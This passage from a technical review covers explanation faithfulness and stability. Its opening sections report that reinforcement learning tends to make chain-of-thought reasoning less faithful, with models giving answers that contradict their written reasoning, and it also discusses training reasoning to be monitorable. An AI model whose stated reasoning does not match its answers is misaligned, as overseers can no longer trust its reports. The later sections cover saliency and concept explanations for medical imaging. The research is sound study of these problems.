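For example, suppose a model correctly calculates 17 + 25 as 42, and the inserted argument omits the carry, giving 32. A model that follows this argument and answers 32 is faithful but wrong. One that answers 42 without mentioning the error is unfaithful, because its answer contradicts its reasoning. One that points out the error and answers 42 also fails the test, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The test can therefore penalize a model for openly catching mistakes.

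Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples, while the reinforcement learning here mainly rewards correct final answers and the right format. The test includes only questions where the flawed argument contradicts the model's own conclusion, so the table also gives the share of questions that met this condition.

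| Version | MiMo-7B, faithful | Questions included | Olmo-3-7B, faithful | Questions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 69% | 65.9% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 74% | 61.4% | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | 54% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both | 46.3% | 72% | 50.9% | 73% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. These are the fairest comparisons because a similar share of questions qualified before and after reinforcement learning. The comparison between Olmo's base and supervised versions is less reliable because far fewer questions qualified for the base version.

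Some of the fall could reflect better error-catching. But in the main experiment, most failures came from inconsistent reasoning after the insertion, and fewer came from the insertion having no effect. That experiment covered 12 models, including two of the MiMo versions in the table. Han and colleagues suggest that training rewards the final answer even when it doesn't follow from the reasoning. When they scored outputs from four models with a common reward for step-by-step reasoning, inconsistent outputs averaged slightly higher than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). They also found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness across models and tasks.

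Two other studies found similar declines. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness generally fell as reinforcement learning continued in models that process images and text. Rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning consistent did not prevent this, because training settled on shortcuts. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) examined models that reason with internal vectors instead of words. It changed the links in a problem so that a different answer became correct. As training continued, accuracy could rise while the models became less responsive to these changes.

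Fine-tuning can make reasoning more faithful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that supervised training on worked reasoning improved faithfulness in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning for more faithful reasoning lowered accuracy by about 20% on a test of truthful answers.

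Written reasoning can also change a lot while most answers stay the same. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B before and after training meant to make its reasoning easier to monitor. The trained version wrote much longer reasoning, but the two versions gave the same answer on 87 of 100 anecdotes, or on 85 when the prompt contained a cue towards one answer. Some of the disagreement may be random, because a single model can answer differently on separate attempts. Neither the matching answers nor the extra length shows which version's reasoning is more faithful.

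### Explaining the change itself

Comparing two explanations does not establish why they differ, so Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining a model update. They illustrate the requirements with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice.

| Requirement | Evidence in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Compare both models under the same conditions | The same prompts and methods for both |
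| Locate the change | Largest difference in the third-to-last of 24 layers |
| Connect it to the change in behaviour | The word "mild" gained the most influence |
| Check that the result is robust | Same word and layer with three random seeds |
| Rule out general effects of training | A second model fine-tuned on correct advice |
| Test the cause | Activations copied between the two models |
| Find a way to correct the behaviour | Shifting activations in one direction made advice safer |
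| Establish when the change began | Not tested |
| Keep a record of data and methods | Prompts, code and training details available |
| State the limits of each claim | Correlations reported separately from causal tests |

On 93 prompts that described emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time and the harmful model 10.8%. The model fine-tuned on correct advice, which Ciaperoni and colleagues call a placebo, did so 36.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original. The harmful content, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore caused the decline.

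The comparison also revealed changes that an explanation of the harmful model alone would have missed. In one prompt, "headache" had the highest attribution in that model, but the attribution of "mild" had increased the most after fine-tuning. Ciaperoni and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from both models. Eight of the 20 features that changed most had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the harmful model's 20 most active features.

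To test the cause, they copied activations from the original model into the third-to-last layer of the harmful model as it wrote each answer. This raised the harmful model's urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, recovering almost two-thirds of the drop from the original model's 29.0%. Copying into an early layer had no significant effect. Copying activations from the harmful model into the original lowered the original's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%.

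These results show that the difference between the activations affects the advice, which a similarity score cannot establish. They are weaker evidence about where the change originated. In a 14-billion-parameter model, both similarity measures pointed to the last layer, but Ciaperoni and colleagues chose the third-to-last layer because copying the last one would trivially reproduce the original model's output. The third-to-last layer is so close to the output that it may also carry much of the answer, including the effects of changes in earlier layers.

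The role of "mild" is also uncertain, since a change in attribution is only a correlation. Testers could delete the word from the prompts and measure whether the harmful model recommended urgent care more often. A larger increase than in the original and placebo models would support the explanation.

In a further experiment that used only the models' answers, Ciaperoni and colleagues added a phrase suggesting that the symptoms were serious. This significantly increased urgent-care recommendations from an original Llama model, but not from its harmful version or from a placebo trained on creative writing. They conclude that the loss of sensitivity was not specific to the harmful training. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the harmful and placebo models ran from −12.9 to 7.5 percentage points, so the harmful training could still have had a considerable effect of its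 own.

Ciaperoni and colleagues reject the objection that behavioural tests are enough, arguing that such tests cannot explain a problem or guide its repair. In their main example, however, the urgent-care test alone detected the harm, and comparing it with the placebo identified the cause. The internal analysis added a way to make the advice safer without retraining the model. A separate analysis found similar training examples that engineers could remove.

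Another limitation is that the approach explains only changes in a chosen behaviour that exceed a set threshold. If the tumour model switched from relying on nuclei to relying on tint without losing accuracy, an auditor who monitored only accuracy would find no change to explain. The auditor would have to choose a more specific behaviour, such as accuracy on the tint-altered slides suggested earlier.

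## How should an explanation comparison be set up and reported?

A badly designed comparison can mislead even an auditor who has chosen what to monitor. Several earlier results are hard to interpret because the clean and corrupted inputs may not match, the saliency maps are for a decision rule that the adapted model no longer uses, or a similarity score is reported without a chance level. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the comparison in advance, running four controls, and reporting individual changes as well as averages.

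### A procedure

As before, A and B are the source model's explanations of the clean and shifted input, and D and C are the adapted model's explanations of the same two inputs. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the comparison: C against A for restoration, or C against B for the effect of adaptation. Report A against B and D against A alongside it.
2. Pair each input with its own clean version, and use the same inputs for every adaptation method. Bahumanya and colleagues did the latter by drawing one random subset of patches per hospital. If the two images differ in position or angle, align the maps before comparing them.
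3. Save the exact model that made each prediction, including its normalisation statistics and any stored templates. Ozechi recommends treating an explanation as belonging to the model that produced it, so each stored explanation needs a model version.
4. Explain the deployed decision rule. The function given to the explanation method must reproduce the deployed system's class and confidence. A map of T3A computed through the old final layer would fail this check.
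5. Test the explanations for faithfulness on the frozen models, with a random-attribution baseline.
6. Report accuracy and calibration before and after adaptation, which parameters could change, the batch size, the number of update steps and when the model resets. Bahumanya and colleagues include all of these in their reporting checklist.

### Four controls

| Control | Expected result | Problem it can reveal |
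|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that changes nothing | Exactly 1 | Faulty code, or an explanation method that varies by itself |
| Randomly paired inputs | Well below the real score | A score that any two inputs would get |
| Repeated adaptation with new seeds | Close to 1 | Movement due to chance |
| A second explanation method | The same conclusion | A result specific to one method |

For the first control, the researcher runs the full adaptation code with a learning rate of zero and the source model's normalisation statistics. B and C should then be identical. If the comparison uses the clean reference, the control has to use clean inputs, because on shifted inputs it would measure the effect of the shift.

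*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, lacks such a control, which makes one of its results hard to interpret. The paper compares saliency maps of clean and corrupted medical images without adapting the models. One method, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over randomly altered copies of an image. For a ResNet-50 on skin images, its clean and corrupted maps had a structural similarity of 0.62 under a loss of contrast, 0.61 under JPEG compression and 0.61 under speckle noise, although accuracy was 90%, 77% and 73% respectively. The nearly constant similarity suggests that much of the difference between clean and corrupted maps may come from SmoothGrad's randomness. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same clean image would show how much the maps differ from randomness alone.

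*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) proposes handling this kind of randomness by treating each feature's score as a distribution and finding how far down the ranking the order remains reliable. If the top three features keep their places in repeated runs but the fourth and fifth often swap, a swap between those two after adaptation means little.

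Random pairs give the chance level, as explained earlier for cosine. The third control measures noise from the adaptation itself, such as the order of the test images or the random choice of parameters that CoTTA resets. The researcher adapts the same source model twice and compares the two results with each other and with the source. Suppose every run moves an explanation by the same shift, of length m, plus an independent random movement that averages zero and has a mean squared length of s². The average squared distance is then m² + s² from the source explanation and 2s² between two runs. If these distances are 0.10 and 0.12, then s² is 0.06 and m² is 0.04, so noise accounts for more than half of the squared distance from the source.

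A second explanation method matters because the choice of method can reverse a ranking. Elangovan and Ting compared three chest X-ray networks with AUCs above 99%. LayerCAM ranked InceptionV3 as the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777, but Grad-CAM++ ranked DenseNet201 above it and lowered InceptionV3's score by 17.3%. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* finds that most studies in its field use a single method and report only isolated successes, although different methods can give contradictory results. If two methods give conflicting results for an adaptation, removal tests can help show which to trust.

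### Concepts that reverse after retraining

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) show why a result from one trained model may not generalize. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long recordings. It reached an AUC of 0.976 on new patients. They tested how three concepts affected its predictions at three depths in the network.

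Their method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for windows with and without a concept. The classifier learns a direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The TCAV score is the share of test windows for which moving the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more confident of atrial fibrillation. Jennah and colleagues built each vector 200 times from random subsets of windows and compared the scores with those from randomly labelled windows. They also repeated the analysis with vectors built only from windows without atrial fibrillation, so that a concept could not act as a proxy for the diagnosis.

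Finally, they retrained the network four times with new starting weights and a new data order. Each cell of the table shows how many of the five models had a significantly positive, significantly negative or non-significant association.

| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat timing | 5 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 2 |
| Abnormal beats | 5 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
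| Distance to a rhythm change | 2 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

Jennah and colleagues count three of the nine combinations as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. Their rule for replication requires a significant result in the same direction in all five models. One of the three, distance to a rhythm change at the middle layer, fails this rule because its result was not significant in the original model, so only two combinations replicated, both at the early layer.

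At the original model's final layer, the association with distance to a rhythm change was significant at p < 0.001 with and without the control for the diagnosis, yet two of the retrained models had a significant association in the opposite direction. The 200 repetitions could not show that retraining might reverse the association because they all used the same network. Five models are too few to estimate how often reversals occur, and the paper gives an AUC only for the original, so some of the others may have been less accurate.

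For one particular model, the noise level should come from repeated adaptation rather than from these results, because adaptation starts from that model's weights. But a general claim, such as "Tent reverses this concept", needs several source models, since the concept's original direction may have been due to chance in training.

The noise level can also differ between classes. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models that differed only in their seeds and compared equally accurate ones on texts they all classified the same way. In one task, texts in the first class always contained the name "John", while those in the second had a random word instead. The correlation between one model's word scores and the mean of the other models' scores averaged about 0.7 for the second class, significantly lower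 than for the first. Random explanations would have a correlation of about 0. A correlation of 0.7 after adaptation would therefore be normal for the second class but a sign of real change for the first.

Researchers can find which stage the noise comes from by varying one stage at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) fixed a learned dictionary of concepts and retrained only the component that selects concepts for each patient. The importance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.87 across seeds.

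The random examples that TCAV contrasts with the concept are one source of noise. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score may stay noisy, however, because it counts only the sign of each input's response, and a response near zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. With 2,000 random examples, averaging ten runs of 200 is therefore better than doing one run with all 2,000.

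Averaging whole models can help too. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that individual models sometimes disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the same prediction, and that ensembles gave more consistent attributions. But an ensemble's attributions explain the predictions only if the ensemble makes them.

### Should changed predictions be left out?

As mentioned earlier, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare two maps only when the predicted class is the same for both images. In their benchmark, the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), they also report retention, the share of images that pass this filter:

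retention = (images with the same predicted class) / (all images)

FASS covers four attribution methods, four networks and about 70,000 images, with five changes to each image. Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. The gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.21, about twice the largest difference between networks for a single method.

On ImageNet, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar retained 36–68% of images after a 15-degree rotation and 70–73% after adding noise, depending on the network. They retained fewer than 0.1% after a 20-pixel sideways shift, brightening or JPEG compression. They attribute the low figure for the sideways shift to the black border it leaves, but rotation leaves black corners too. A fault in the code could also explain it, and a simple first check would be a shift of zero pixels, which should retain every image. The paper also reports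 at least 553 retained pairs in every condition, but 0.1% of the 40,000 ImageNet images is only 40.

A comparison should also report the score expected by chance. FASS rescales rank correlation so that random order scores 0.5. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.60 on ImageNet corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 to 0.16. LIME's ranking was thus preserved little better than chance, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe it as comparatively well preserved. They also found that rotation disturbed maps more than noise did. This may be partly an artefact, because a map that correctly follows a rotated object no longer lines up with the original pixel by pixel.

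Filtering images by prediction creates a selection effect when adaptation changes many predictions. On the bird photographs from Abootorabi and colleagues, keeping only images whose predictions match the clean predictions would leave 46.5% of images for Tent and 68.7% for ProtoTTA. The two methods' averages would then cover different images, and Tent's images would probably be easier.

Averaging cosine similarity only over images whose predictions are preserved can make the better method look worse. Suppose two methods both average 0.95 on the same 500 easy images. The first changes the prediction on all other images, while the second also preserves it on 200 harder images, with an average cosine of 0.80. After filtering, the first method averages 0.95 and the second 0.91. Comparing them only on the 500 images whose predictions both preserve would give 0.95 for each.

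The filter's effect also depends on the reference. With the source-model reference, the filter discards every image on which adaptation corrected an error, and these may be the most interesting cases. With the clean reference, it discards images on which adaptation failed to restore the original prediction, which probably makes restoration look more successful than it was.

Researchers should therefore report retained and changed predictions separately. For the changed predictions, they can explain the same class in both models, for example by mapping the evidence for "tumour" even when the adapted model predicts "healthy". The retained predictions also need a confidence check, because the filter accepts a prediction even if its confidence has fallen from 99% to 51%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest a confidence threshold as an extension.

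### What averages conceal

Suppose a hospital adapts a concept model that labels tissue as tumour or healthy, and a researcher checks 1,000 slides from the shifted distribution with known labels. The leading concepts have changed if the three that contribute most to the prediction are different after adaptation.

| Before → after adaptation | Same leading concepts | Changed leading concepts | Total |
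|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Incorrect → correct | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct → incorrect | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Incorrect → incorrect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after adaptation, even though 200 predictions changed. Accuracy also doesn't show that the leading concept changed for 140 slides that the model classified correctly both times.

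Suppose the cosine between the old and new concept scores is 0.98 when the leading concepts stay the same and 0.78 when they change. The mean is high, at 0.92, even though nearly a third of the explanations have new leading concepts. The mean also doesn't distinguish the 70 explanations that changed when the model corrected an error from the 80 that changed when it made a new one.

Keeping only slides whose predictions did not change would leave 800 slides and raise the mean cosine similarity to 0.94. The share of slides with new leading concepts would fall from 31% to 20%, because 75% of the excluded slides had new leading concepts.

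The researcher should examine the 140 slides most closely, because a check of accuracy alone would miss them. Removal tests could show whether the model's reasons changed or only its explanations. The researcher should also break the table down by disease and scanner, in case one group accounts for most of the changes.

### Measurement without clean copies

Without clean copies, a hospital can still compare the adapted model with a frozen source model. Bahumanya and colleagues suggest that a large change in the explanations could trigger a review, recalibration or a return to the frozen model. But this comparison cannot show whether adaptation restored or damaged an explanation, or whether the shift had already damaged it.

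An explanation comparison cannot reveal a pure concept shift without labels or other outside information. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this limit for monitors that use only a model's inputs and predictions. When the experiment changed only the labels, every monitor gave the same reading as it did with no shift.

Other monitors estimate whether performance has fallen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts while raising few alarms about harmless ones. A hospital could use this method to decide when to investigate, but not to determine whether the model's reasons have changed. *FMMO* (2026) tracks explanation stability and estimates performance from the model's confidence. This is useful for a fixed model,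 but adaptation can distort confidence and therefore the estimate.

A hospital could compare the adapted model's concept scores on new images indirectly with the clean data, using the stored class means and covariances that Choi and colleagues use for alignment. Collecting these statistics may not take much data. *CAFA* (2022) adapts models using similar statistics of internal features, and about 5% of the training images were enough for good accuracy after adaptation, although monitoring may need more.

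This check can detect a "stripes" score that has fallen for tigers in general. It can miss changes to individual explanations, because if two tigers' scores of 0.7 and 0.9 are swapped, the mean and variance stay the same. A real change in the patients can also look like a fault. Without labels, the hospital has to group images by predicted class, so misclassified images will end up in the wrong groups. And for a method such as CONDA, which adjusts the model to match these statistics, a good match is not independent evidence.

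The hospital can fill all four cells with simulated corruption, by blurring or recolouring its old slides and adapting a copy of the model to them. It can then measure whether a method restores explanations under a known disturbance. Which explanation method looks more stable can depend on the measure. When Repetto and colleagues reduced the contrast of skin images for a DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM++ had the better structural similarity (0.95 against 0.60), but SmoothGrad had the smaller pixel distance (8.6 against 11.9). The main limitation of simulation is that a real scanner may alter images in ways it omits, so a method that works on simulated blur may still fail on the new machine.

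The most direct evidence comes from scanning a small sample of slides on both the old and new machines, as Ryu and colleagues did with five scanners. After aligning the images, the hospital can measure restoration under the real shift. But a small sample can miss rare failures. If adaptation ruins the explanation for 2% of slides, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Even if no failures appear in 50 slides, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Taking many patches from each slide does not solve this, because patches from one patient are not independent. It would be better to scan more patients, including enough with each rare disease to examine it separately.
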